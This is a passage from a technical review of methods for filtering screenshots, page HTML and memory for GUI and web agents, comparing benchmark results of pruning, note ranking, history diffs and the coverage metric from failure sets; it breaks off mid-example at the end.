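The module learns from a target score that combines two parts. The first, with a weight of 0.8, is how much of the patch lies inside the correct element. The second, with a weight of 0.2, ignores the instruction. A program joins neighbouring patches of almost the same colour into regions, and a patch in a region of $n$ patches gets

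$$\frac{1}{\max(1, \ln(n+1))}$$

A patch that differs from all its neighbours scores 1, while one in a blank background of 1,000 patches scores about 0.14.

The filter keeps a fixed share of the patches. The model tracks each patch's row and column, and simply deleting the other patches leaves gaps in the sequence that make it locate things less accurately. FocusUI therefore replaces each unbroken run of deleted patches with a single marker at the position of the last patch in the run. In a test with half of the patches removed, accuracy was 29.2% without the markers and 42.3% with them.

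The main results are for ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 instructions for professional software with large, crowded screens. The 7-billion-parameter version of FocusUI found the right element 48.3% of the time with all patches, 46.5% with half and 45.1% with 30%. Removing 70% of the patches cut the time per example by only 30%, from 1.75 to 1.22 seconds. Pruning methods designed for ordinary photographs did far worse. One of them, FastV, reduced another small model's accuracy from 26.1% to 4.8% when it kept 30% of the patches.

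FocusUI mostly saves time and memory. Accuracy usually fell, though it rose slightly in a few comparisons with half of the patches, so these results give little reason to think that the extra patches were distracting the model. Much of what the filter removes is probably blank. In *Where and How to Prune* (2026), background made up about 64% of the patches in four sets of agent screenshots. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the scorer on only one of its two parts, the part that ignores the instruction did slightly better (41.1% against 39.8%), but the gap could be chance. *AQuaUI* (2026) is the image counterpart of filtering by fixed rules. It relies on layout alone, using one token for a large uniform region and more for detailed ones.

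FocusUI's test is also easier for a relevance filter than an agent's whole task, because the instruction already describes the element to find, such as "press Edit beside the delivery address", and the planning is done. The scorer learns to keep what the model should click, but this training does little to teach it to keep text that the agent only needs to read, such as an error message.

### When the next step needs a different patch

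Dropping patches from a screenshot can also cause problems at later steps. To save time, a model can cache its processed form of a screenshot and reuse it. Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that patches deleted before caching are missing at every later step unless the model processes the screenshot again. On the address form, the patches around "Street" might be the most relevant at first, but the agent will soon need those around "Save".

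TRACE needs no training. It uses a detector to find likely buttons and text fields, then ranks patches of the screenshot by whether they belong to one, how well they match the instruction, and how much they differ from patches already chosen. It reserves some of its budget for patches spread over the whole screen. When a screenshot becomes part of the history, TRACE deletes more of the patches it had kept.

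The table gives accuracy with GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model for operating interfaces. Each filter kept 10% of the patches on ScreenSpot-Pro. On the other two benchmarks, which score steps in recorded tasks, each filter kept 50% of the patches from the current screenshot and 10% of those from older ones.

| Patches kept | ScreenSpot-Pro, % | Mind2Web, % | AndroidControl, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.3 | 52.9 | 60.4 |
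| Random choice | 6.1 | 35.1 | 58.8 |
| By relevance and variety (CDPruner) | 11.3 | 27.9 | 54.6 |
| TRACE | 37.6 | 45.5 | 60.2 |

CDPruner, a general method that selects varied patches relevant to the instruction, did worse than random selection on both sets of recorded tasks. It wasn't designed for interfaces, so this doesn't show that every relevance filter would fail, but it is a reason not to score patches only by how well they match the user's goal. AndroidControl is a weak test of any of these filters, since even random selection lost less than 2 points.

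### Notes about what each element does

Sometimes the agent can see the right element but can't tell what it does. *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o misidentified an icon in the app QQ Music that recognizes a song from its sound. An agent can avoid such mistakes by keeping notes on the apps it uses, but these notes lengthen the prompt, so they need filtering too.

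GUI-explorer writes its notes before it receives any real task:

1. A model looks at an app's current screen and the list of screens its developers declared, and proposes up to ten things a user might do.
2. The agent tries each one for up to 30 steps. The model then proposes more tasks from the screen where the agent stopped, and this continues to a set depth.
3. A program compares the screens before and after each action and discards the action if they are nearly identical, since it probably did nothing.
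4. For each remaining action, GPT-4o compares the two screens and describes in a sentence or two what the element generally does.
5. The program stores this note with a small picture of the element.

The agent doesn't have to complete the proposed tasks, because a wrong click also shows what a button does. The exploration produced over 1,300 notes on 46 apps.

At each step of a real task, the program crops an image of every element on the screen, turns each image into an embedding, and retrieves the notes stored with the most similar images. This works even for an icon without a name. If the "Edit" button on the account page were only a pencil, the program might retrieve a note saying that tapping it opens a form for changing an item. But the same pencil could start a drawing in another app, so the note could be wrong there. The program would also retrieve notes for the parcel and language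 links, because it searches for every element on the screen.

The notes therefore need a second stage that takes the task into account. A language model receives the user's instruction and two notes, and chooses the more useful note. The program ranks the full list with a merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their top notes. The number of comparisons grows roughly as *n* log *n*, and 40 notes need at most 177. The sorted notes go into the agent's prompt as tips.

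Xie and colleagues don't insert the whole collection, for two reasons. Limiting the notes to elements on the current screen keeps the agent from planning actions that aren't possible on that screen, and the model makes fewer mistakes when the most relevant notes come first. Their method sets no limit on how many of the retrieved notes enter the prompt, so the picture matching accounts for most of the filtering and the ranking mainly changes the order.

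### What the notes and their ranking add

GUI-explorer with GPT-4o completed 53.7% of the hardest English single-app tasks in SPA-Bench, a phone benchmark. Removing the notes lowered this by 12.2 points. With notes from exploring AndroidWorld's apps instead of SPA-Bench's, the success rate was still 4.3 points higher than with no notes, so some of what the agent learned carried over to unfamiliar apps.

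To test the ranking, the team asked models to explain what an element does, using 500 examples from 43 apps. One version of the test gave the model only the screen before the element was used, and the other also included the screen afterwards. The table shows the error rates of Qwen2-VL-72B.

| What the model receives | Screen before, % wrong | Screens before and after, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 22.8 | 19.8 |
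| Notes, unranked | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Notes, each judged useful or not by a model | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Notes ranked by a model's confidence scores | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Notes ranked by comparing pairs | 6.8 | 6.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the notes themselves. Ranking them in pairs lowered the error rate by another 3 percentage points (15 of the 500 examples) in the first version and by almost nothing in the second. Judging each note separately, the approach closest to an ordinary filter, helped slightly in one version and hurt in the other. Comparing the usefulness of two notes is probably easier for a model than deciding whether one note is useful enough.

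Ranking is also slow. It took an average of 28.5 seconds per step, or 43% of the total time, although it added only about $0.0015 to a cost of $0.064. A method that ranks notes in overlapping groups was just as accurate, but Xie and colleagues prefer to compare notes in pairs because many comparisons can run at the same time.

### Notes that are out of date or wrong

A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can become misleading after an app update. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44% had the same path from start to finish in both versions. In the rest, developers had made changes such as adding or removing steps, moving the starting point or renaming a button.

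A relevance filter can't catch outdated paths, because an outdated path to "change delivery address" still matches that task perfectly and would rank first. Han and colleagues instead train the agent to judge the path it receives. Before each action, the agent labels the path "follow", "partial" or "ignore", based on whether the path has the same goal, fits what the agent has done so far and suggests something the current screen allows.

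For training, the team took correct paths from automatic exploration and made altered copies, so it always knew the right label. The table shows how six kinds of path changed the percentage of correct steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with the same model without a path. The model with ordinary training learned only to choose actions and saw no stored paths before the test.

| Stored path | Ordinary training, points | Trained to judge paths, points |
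|---|---|---|
| Correct | +13.1 | +20.4 |
| Correct but reworded | +4.9 | +15.5 |
| Irrelevant steps inserted | +3.7 | +11.8 |
| Steps missing | −1.6 | +9.0 |
| Correct start, wrong ending | −3.7 | +8.2 |
| Path to a different goal | −1.6 | +6.1 |

The last row is suspicious, because a path that the agent should ignore seems to help by 6 points. The path may still give the agent information about the app. But the model that learned to judge paths always had one in its training examples, so removing the path at test time may artificially lower its score. If so, all the gains in that column are too large.

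The results on live phone software are more modest. Qwen3-VL-4B received the same mixture of good and bad paths on 144 tasks from three benchmarks. When the model had only ordinary training, the paths lowered its success rate by 6 to 10 points on every benchmark. When it was trained to judge the paths, they raised its success rate by 7.7 points on MobileWorld, made almost no difference on AndroidLab, and still lowered it by 2.6 points on AndroidWorld.

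The judgements also became less reliable when the errors came from real app updates. On a scale where 100 means no missed or false labels, four trained models averaged 91 for paths they should follow, but only 59 for partly useful paths and 64 for useless ones. Such an agent will often recognise a good path but sometimes rely on a bad one. A path labelled "ignore" also stays in the prompt, so it still uses tokens.

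### Sending only what changed

Agents often drop all past observations, as *TimeWarp*'s do. In April 2026, Enomoto and colleagues tested this choice in *Read More, Think More* by running agents on WorkArena's 330 tasks with accessibility trees from up to nine earlier steps. They compared including each earlier tree in full with including only its changes from the step before. The table gives success rates in percent, with the amount of reasoning in brackets.

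| Model | No past observations | Nine, complete | Nine, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (high) | 45.5 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (low) | 28.5 | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 33.6 | 40.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
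| gpt-oss-20b (low) | 20.0 | 23.9 | 24.2 |

Including a history of complete trees improved results in all nine rows, by an average of 4.3 points. Most of these gains are too small to be conclusive alone, but improvement in all nine is unlikely to be luck. A history of changes only improved eight rows and made gpt-oss-120b with high reasoning slightly worse, for an average gain of 3.7 points.

For GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, the average input per step was 39,011 tokens with complete history and 13,670 (35%) with changes only, and the success rate was the same. Without history, the average was 6,720 tokens, about half the changes-only figure.

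On the half-finished address form, the changes would look roughly like this, shown as whole lines although Enomoto and colleagues compared the text character by character:

```
typed in "Street"    - 51  textbox  "Street"  "12 Mill Road"
                     + 51  textbox  "Street"  "8 Oak Lane"
pressed "Save"       + 53  text     "Required"
```

This filter doesn't use the task, yet it keeps the word "Required", which filtering by similarity to the task would probably remove. It works because the changes after an action are usually its results. An agent that can see that pressing "Save" produced "Required" has less reason to press it again. Enomoto and colleagues found that agents with history repeated their previous action less often, and that agents that repeated themselves less succeeded more often.

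These tasks last at most 15 steps, so the history never gets very long. The team also didn't combine history with full HTML, which would be far larger.

### Old screenshots

Past screenshots take more tokens and computation than past text. In Chen and colleagues' first tests on AITW, adding the last four actions as text raised step success from 62.5% to 66.0% and took 81 tokens. Adding the four matching screenshots raised it to 69.0%, but took another 1,143 tokens and more than quadrupled the computation.

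SimpAgent processes old screenshots normally through the model's first few layers, then drops all their tokens. By then, the tokens for the neighbouring actions contain some of the information from the screenshots. This saved 27% of the computation but lowered step success to 67.3%. Training the model to give the same answers with and without the dropped tokens brought the rate back up to 68.9%. The saving is limited because the model still has to process every screenshot in those first layers.

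Other methods choose which parts of an old screenshot to keep. *SpecGUI* (2026) chooses them using the attention that a small helper model gave each part in earlier turns. *Where and How to Prune* found that the background of past screenshots was "not dispensable".

Screenshots from other tasks can also serve as examples. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini screenshots from earlier, similar tasks while it worked on 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld. A language model then labelled the causes of each failure, and a failure could have several. The table gives success rates and the frequency of each cause, in percent.

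| | No memory | Full screenshots | Crops | Crops, chosen by sub-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 18.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Misunderstood the task or plan | 82.6 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| Misread the screen | 73.1 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 32.3 |
| Didn't find a hidden command | 67.1 | 78.8 | 60.3 | 52.5 |
| Aimed at the right target but missed | 27.5 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 22.5 |

Full screenshots helped the agent understand its situation, but it missed more hidden commands and clicked in the wrong place more often. The success rate rose by only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. In one task, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without memory, it looked in the wrong menu. With a full screenshot from a similar task, it learned that it needed a small icon in the sidebar but misjudged the icon's position. With a crop of the sidebar, it clicked the icon correctly.

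The crops are small cut-outs of the area where an earlier action took effect, which a program finds by comparing the screens before and after the action. Crops alone scored 5.4 points higher than full screenshots, about one and a half standard errors, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The last column shows Choi and colleagues' complete system, which also divides the task into sub-tasks and has separate examples for recovering from mistakes. Its 8.9-point gain over no memory is too large to be chance, but only part of it comes from filtering because the system has these other features. On WebForge, a web benchmark, the agent solved one of 50 tasks (2.0%) with or without memory.

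Cropping an old screenshot around the click is legitimate, unlike in Chen and colleagues' test, because the program already knows where the click was. However, the agent may later need something from elsewhere on that screen. If the user asks for the old delivery address after the agent has replaced it, a crop of the "Edit" button won't show that address.

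## Measuring whether a filter keeps what the agent needs

Two filters might each cut the account page from seven lines to three. One keeps the heading, the address and "Edit", while the other keeps the address, "Track delivery" and "Change language". Only the first lets the agent change the address. The size of the filtered page measures how much the filter removed, but it reveals little about whether the agent can still do its task.

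Recall is more informative. Zhang and colleagues report that even the smallest of their trained keyword models put the right element among the top five or so more than 95% of the time. But that figure counts only the element the agent has to act on at each step. If the account page had two "Edit" buttons, the agent would also need the text beside them to tell them apart, and a filter could delete that text without lowering recall.

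### One missing element over a whole task

Suppose that a filter keeps everything the agent needs at 98% of steps, and that a single miss is enough to fail the task. The chance that a 15-step task survives intact is then

$$0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$$

The filter makes a mistake at only one step in fifty, but it ruins about one task in four. To leave 90% of 15-step tasks intact, it would have to keep everything needed at 99.3% of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps $n$ at which the chance of success falls to $s$, when each step succeeds with probability $p$:

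$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 98% per step, the chance falls to one half after about 34 steps. At 99% it takes about 69.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the formula only a baseline, because real runs can do much better or worse.

Misses are unlikely to be independent. A filter that always drops unlabelled icons will fail repeatedly in one app and never in another. The misses would affect only 2% of tasks if they all fell in the same few tasks, and 30% if no task had more than one. The true share of tasks with no misses is therefore between 70% and 98%, and the 74% from the formula is close to the worst case.

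Agents also recover from many errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues studied 1,403 errors in recorded runs where the agent had no outside help (*When to Intervene?*, 2026). Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, usually within two or three steps. If an agent recovered from a third of the filter's misses, the 98% filter would leave about 82% of 15-step tasks unharmed.

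That is probably too hopeful for filtering. In one recorded error, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, then noticed and went back. It could do this because the departure field was still available. A filter that deletes the right field may well delete it again at the next step, and a filter with fixed rules certainly will if the page hasn't changed.

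One error can also lead to others. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the history. The models made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong totals. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, so the effect may matter less for agents built on recent models.

### Finding what matters by deleting it

To measure what a filter loses, we need to know which parts of a page the agent needs. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (May 2026), Enomoto and colleagues take a run in which an agent succeeded, delete part of the page at one step, and check whether the agent now fails. The smallest deletion that makes it fail is the minimal failure set.

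The parts they delete are smaller than whole elements. An element's tag, its text and each of its attributes count as separate items, so the agent could lose the word "Edit" but still see that there is a button. If $H$ is the set of all items on the page, and $f(X) = 1$ means that the agent fails without the items in $X$, the minimal failure set is

$$X^* = \arg\min_{X \subseteq H,\; f(X)=1} |X|$$

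Finding it exactly would mean testing every possible combination, and even 30 items have over a billion. The team uses a shortcut:

1. At each step of the successful run, the agent reports which items it relied on.
2. A program deletes all of those items at one step, and the agent continues from there to the end of the task.
3. If the agent fails in two separate runs, the program puts the items back in groups. When the agent still fails with a group restored, that group wasn't necessary for the failure, and the program drops it from the set.
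4. The program repeats this with smaller groups until restoring any single remaining item prevents the failure.

Rerunning a whole WorkArena task for every test would take too long, so in steps 3 and 4 the program only checks whether the agent repeats the wrong action it took in step 2. WebLINX scores single steps, so testing on it doesn't require rerunning a whole task.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 succeeded in 63 of 99 runs on WorkArena. A sample of 321 steps from these runs yielded 59 failure sets, averaging 1.93 items each. WebLINX yielded 42 sets, averaging 1.50 items. Most sets on both benchmarks contain a single item.

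Only 81 of the 321 WorkArena steps passed the second stage. At most of the others, the agent presumably managed without the items it had named, either because it didn't need them or because it found another way. This is further evidence that one miss often doesn't make the agent fail. However, the program deleted the items at only one step, and the agent had the full page again at the next, which an agent behind a filter would not.

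Coverage is the fraction of failure sets that a filter keeps whole:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of sets kept whole}}{\text{number of sets}}$$

A filter that keeps only one item of a two-item set gets no credit. Measuring coverage requires no website or acting model. Testing 11 methods in 32 settings on WorkArena took 48.2 minutes with coverage, compared with 232.4 hours with a real agent.

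Coverage also ranks filters in nearly the same order as the agent's success rate does. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.89 on WorkArena and 0.71 on WebLINX. Some correlation is inevitable because keeping more of the page raises both coverage and success, but after correcting for size it was still 0.88 and 0.79. When WorkArena's 33 kinds of task were repeatedly split into two random groups, coverage on one group predicted the ranking by success on the other, with an average correlation of 0.84. Coverage is therefore a good way to choose between filters, though it doesn't give the success rate itself.

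### Eleven methods compared

The 11 methods include two baselines, the full HTML and a random selection of elements. A third method keeps only the HTML elements that also appear in the accessibility tree. BM25, embeddings, Prune4Web and FocusAgent work much as described earlier, and a variant of the embedding method has a language model write the search query. The last three are an embedding model and two pruning programs that the team trained on separate failure sets.

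The table shows results on WorkArena with Qwen3.5-122B as the acting model. For filters with an adjustable length, it uses the setting closest in size to the smaller of the two trained programs.

| Filter | Share kept, % | Success, % | Seconds to filter one page | Seconds per step in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full HTML) | 100 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 65.7 |
| Elements in the accessibility tree | 50 | 36.4 | 0.27 | 34.8 |
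| BM25, top 50 | 24 | 12.1 | 0.12 | 30.6 |
| Embeddings, top 50 | 26 | 28.8 | 2.95 | 34.2 |
| Embeddings, query written by a model, top 50 | 20 | 28.8 | 13.79 | 39.4 |
| Prune4Web, top 10 | 10 | 24.2 | 28.32 | 79.7 |
| FocusAgent, top 50 | 22 | 31.8 | 105.69 | 210.5 |
| Trained pruning program | 18 | 40.9 | 0.10 | 30.2 |

The two time columns come from different runs. For the adjustable filters, the last column is also an average over lists of 10 to 200 elements, so it only roughly reflects the setting in that row.

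With BM25, the agent was about as fast as with the trained program, but it failed nearly nine tasks in ten. Filters that use a language model kept more of what the agent needed than similarity rankings did, especially when they had to cut much of the page. When the filters could keep more of the page, these differences shrank, and even random selection came close to the methods that required more computation.

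Filtering with FocusAgent made each step take over three times as long as reading the full page. Most of that delay probably comes from the team's setup. They adapted FocusAgent to read the full HTML and used Qwen3.5-397B as the selecting model, which is larger than the acting model. In the original design, where GPT-4.1-mini reads the accessibility tree, filtering added only 7.6 seconds per step. The comparison is a good argument against using a large model to filter for a smaller one, but not against FocusAgent's original design.

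The success rates come from 33 tasks with two runs each, so small differences mean little. The trained program's lead over BM25 is far too large to be due to chance, but its 9-point lead over FocusAgent could be.

### Why the best filter depends on the website

BM25 did about as well as embeddings on WebLINX but much worse on WorkArena. To find out why, Enomoto and colleagues deleted one type of content at a time from every page and measured how far coverage fell. These are some of the largest drops, in percentage points. A dash means the item was not among the top five of its type.

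| Content deleted | WorkArena | WebLINX |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 30.5 | 59.5 |
| `value` attributes | 22.0 | 7.1 |
| `id` attributes | 16.9 | – |
| `select` tags (drop-down lists) | 13.6 | – |
| `class` attributes | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| `href` attributes (link addresses) | – | 16.7 |

Matching words works fairly well on WebLINX, which covers ordinary websites, because most of the items in its failure sets are readable text. WorkArena's tasks involve many forms and list filters, and the important items are often codes that identify a field or an option. BM25 can match those codes too, but a user's goal rarely contains the string used as an `id`.

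The drop for `class` shows that deleting class names by a fixed rule is risky, since one in ten WorkArena failure sets includes this attribute.

Similarity failed in one WorkArena task where the agent had to create a user account and, at one step, set the date format by choosing "dd/MM/yyyy" from a drop-down list. That option shares no word with the goal. BM25 left it out even when it could keep 500 elements, and embeddings kept it only in lists of 100 or more. This is the same problem as with the "Edit" button, but it is harder to solve by adding context because a goal about creating a user is only loosely related to date formats.

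### A pruning program trained on failure sets

The date option is easy to keep with a rule that never deletes options from a drop-down list. Enomoto and colleagues had a language model find rules like this. They started with a short Python program that kept interactive elements and anything sharing a word with the goal or the past actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the program repeatedly, using a method called GEPA that builds on the versions that score best. A version earned a point on a training page only if it cut the page to 20% of its length or less and kept the whole failure set. For WorkArena, the search took 70 calls to the model and 1.2 hours.

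The resulting program for WorkArena works as follows:

- It keeps every link, button, input field, drop-down list, option and label.
- It keeps any other element that shares a word with the goal or the past actions, ignoring endings such as "-ing".
- It keeps elements the agent has already used, along with the elements that enclose anything it keeps.
- It deletes all attributes except 18 named ones, such as `id`, `value` and `placeholder`.

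The finished program filters a page in about a tenth of a second because it doesn't use a language model. On the account page, it would keep "Edit" because that is a button, but it would also keep both distracting links for much the same reason. On the half-finished address form, it would delete the word "Required" if that word were in its own element.

With this program, the time per step on WorkArena fell from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds. The acting model's time per step fell from 47 seconds to 12, while the browser and website still took about 18. The success rate fell from 48.5% to 40.9%, which is 84% of its original value. On WebLINX, the time per step fell from 30.0 to 9.7 seconds, and success fell from 14.4% to 12.7%.

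The program therefore increased speed but reduced accuracy. The loss of accuracy is statistically significant on WebLINX but not on WorkArena, where there were so few tasks that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 6. If tasks take the same number of steps with and without the filter, the time spent per completed task falls by about 45%, even counting the time spent on failures. Whether that is worth the lost accuracy depends on the consequences of a failure. The filter would suit someone who can simply run a failed task again, but not someone whose agent might order the wrong item.

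A simpler rule that needs no training, keeping the elements in the accessibility tree, did almost as well on WorkArena. Its success rate was 36.4% at 34.8 seconds per step, and the difference from the program's success rate could easily be chance. Training made more difference to size, since the program kept 18% of the page while the simpler rule kept 50%. On WebLINX, this difference in size also made the program faster, and the simpler rule took 20.5 seconds per step, about twice as long.

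The trained program can also fail by deleting an attribute from an element it keeps. In another task, the agent had to choose "assignment_group" in one drop-down list while building a filter for a list of incidents. The failure set was the `class` attribute of a different drop-down list, which apparently helped the agent tell which list to use. The program kept both lists but deleted `class`, and the agent clicked a "-choose field-" link instead. Embeddings and FocusAgent got this case right because they keep or delete whole elements.

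The team also fine-tuned the embedding model on the failure sets so that it would rank elements containing items from a set higher. Its coverage came close to that of the version with a model-written query, and it took 2.55 seconds per page instead of 13.79. But on WorkArena, success still fell sharply when the list was short. This is probably because the model learned only to move useful elements up the ranking, whereas the search for the pruning program rewarded keeping complete sets within a size limit.

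Neither trained filter was tested on new websites. For WorkArena, the training sets came from the same 33 kinds of task as the test, with different details. The filters may well do worse on unfamiliar websites, as did the rankers that Lù and colleagues trained on WebLINX.

### What coverage doesn't measure

Coverage was measured on 59 cases for one benchmark and 42 for the other. When the team resampled those cases, its correlation with success stayed above 0.8 on WorkArena but could be as low as 0.56 on WebLINX. All the cases come from successful runs, so pages where the agent failed give no failure set, even though the agent may have needed a filter's help on those pages.

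A failure set can also leave out things the agent needs. Suppose the account page has two "Edit" buttons, and the agent needs both the right button and the address text beside it. Deleting either the right button or the text makes the agent fail, so the smallest failure set contains only one of them. A filter could keep that one, delete the other and still get full credit. For the same reason, an average of 1.93 items doesn't show that an agent needs only two things on a page.

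The measure can also be too strict. If either of two clues is enough, the agent fails only when both are missing, so the failure set includes both. For the date option, for example, the set contains the tag and `id` of the drop-down list and the `value` and text of the option. Because of how the search works, restoring any one of these four items stopped the agent from repeating its mistake, but a filter gets credit only for keeping them all. Given the high correlations, these errors evidently don't affect the ranking of filters much, but they make a single coverage figure hard to interpret.

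Coverage also cannot be used to compare filters that rewrite a page, for example by summarising it. Enomoto and colleagues note that two filters would get the same score if they kept the same elements but presented them differently.

The most important gap in coverage is that keeping distractors never lowers the score. A filter that keeps the address, "Edit" and both misleading links scores the same as one that keeps only the address and "Edit", and the full page always scores 100%. Coverage can therefore show that one filter removes less of what the agent needs than another, but not that removing distractors improved the agent's performance. Showing that requires running the agent on both the filtered and the full page.

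## When the full page gives better results

Enomoto and colleagues made this comparison in *Read More, Think More* (April 2026), using 11 models on WorkArena's 330 tasks. Each agent received either the accessibility tree or the HTML, which was on average more than eight times as long and also contained layout information from the page's style rules. The table gives success rates in percent, with the amount of reasoning in brackets where the team varied or explicitly set it.

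| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Change | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (high) | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (low) | 28.5 | 34.5 | +6.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7 | 25.5 | +2.8 | 24.8 |
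| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b (low) | 20.0 | 18.2 | −1.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0 | 39.8 | −5.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 33.2 | 26.1 | −7.1 | 33.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 33.6 | 24.8 | −8.8 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 | – |

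For scores near 50%, a change of about 8 points is twice its standard error, so the largest gains and losses are very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning solved 242 tasks with HTML and 184 with the tree, while gpt-oss-20b solved 91 with HTML and 153 with the tree. There were signs of a similar split in the older Carnegie Mellon experiment, where a filter helped only the weaker model, but the differences were much smaller.

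If tasks take the same number of steps either way, the better results with HTML require GPT-5.1 to read about 6.4 times as many tokens per completed task, even after accounting for failed tasks.

### Which models gain

The paper treats the closed models as more capable than the open ones, which is only roughly true. With the tree, both gpt-oss models at high reasoning scored slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash, but switching to HTML lowered their scores by 8 and 19 points and raised Gemini's by 11. Even at low reasoning, where Gemini solved under 30% of tasks with the tree, it did somewhat better with HTML.

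The models probably differ more in how well they handle long inputs than in general ability. Enomoto and colleagues give this explanation for o3-mini, the only closed model that did worse with the full page. A developer therefore can't predict from a model's score on short pages how well it will handle long ones. Some of the failures by Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss may also come from limited context windows rather than distraction, since both models take in about 128,000 tokens and the longest WorkArena pages are several times that length.

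Small models don't always do worse with HTML. Ishmam and Marino tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on copies of a wiki, a news site and a shop, and results with HTML and accessibility trees never differed by more than about 3 points. But the HTML was much shorter than on WorkArena. The wiki pages averaged 38,000 to 48,000 bytes of HTML, or very roughly 10,000 to 16,000 tokens, while their accessibility trees averaged 22,000 to 25,000 tokens. HTML notation is evidently not a great obstacle, which fits the view that the losses on WorkArena come from the length or content of its pages.

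### More reasoning

The team controlled reasoning with an effort setting for GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss, and with a budget of 128 or 16,384 tokens for Gemini. This is how many points each model gained from the higher setting:

| Model | With the tree | With HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +6.7 | +15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +17.0 | +22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +13.1 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +26.4 | +9.4 |

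The paper concludes that more reasoning increases the benefit of HTML. That is true of GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but their extra gains of 8.7 and 5.2 points are both less than twice their standard errors, which are a little over 5. The clearest effect in the table is in the opposite direction. More reasoning helped gpt-oss-20b far more with the tree than with HTML, by a margin of over three standard errors. I think the paper's conclusion applies only to models that can already handle the long page, and it needs a larger test even for those.

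### Tags or indented lines

The agents received the tree as indented lines and the HTML with its tags, so part of the difference could come from the notation. To check this, the team rewrote each in the other's format. When both had tags, GPT-5.1's gain from HTML fell from 17.5 to 13.3 points, because the tagged tree did better than the indented one. When both were indented, Gemini's gain fell from 11.2 to 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The paper says the pattern holds in either format. HTML does stay ahead in both, but much of Gemini's gain seems to depend on the notation.

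### Tasks gained and lost

The paper also breaks the changes down by type of task. Converted to numbers of tasks, the changes from the tree to HTML are:

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 (high) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (high) | gpt-oss-120b (high) | gpt-oss-20b (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a list | 60 | +39 | +29 | +20 | +6 | +3 |
| Sorting a list | 60 | 0 | +22 | +18 | −8 | −7 |
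| Reading a chart | 40 | +5 | +10 | +11 | +9 | +1 |
| Using a menu | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searching a knowledge base | 10 | 0 | +1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| Filling in a form | 50 | +4 | −6 | −6 | −13 | −18 |
| Ordering from a catalogue | 90 | 0 | +2 | −3 | −20 | −37 |

Claude's advantage comes mostly from list filters, which account for 39 of its 48 additional tasks. In these tasks, the agent sets conditions on a list of records using drop-down lists and text boxes. All five models did better on them with HTML, including the two that did much worse overall. The accessibility tree therefore seems to lack something that these tasks need. On a benchmark with fewer list filters, the average gain could be far smaller.

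### Rejected actions

To find out why HTML helped, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions from GPT-5.1, Gemini and gpt-oss-20b that the browser rejected, and sorted them by error message. With HTML, total errors fell for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but rose for gpt-oss-20b.

The paper's explanation rests mostly on two kinds of error. In the first, the agent names an element that doesn't exist, apparently because reading thousands of element numbers can lead a model to invent some. These errors rose sharply with HTML for gpt-oss-20b and for Gemini at low reasoning, but hardly changed for GPT-5.1. Gemini mostly avoided them at high reasoning.

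In the second, the agent clicks an element that something else covers. These errors fell for all the models, and most for the stronger ones. The team suspects that the models used the `z-index` values in the HTML, which set the order in which overlapping elements are stacked. On the account page with the free-delivery offer, the HTML might include this:

```
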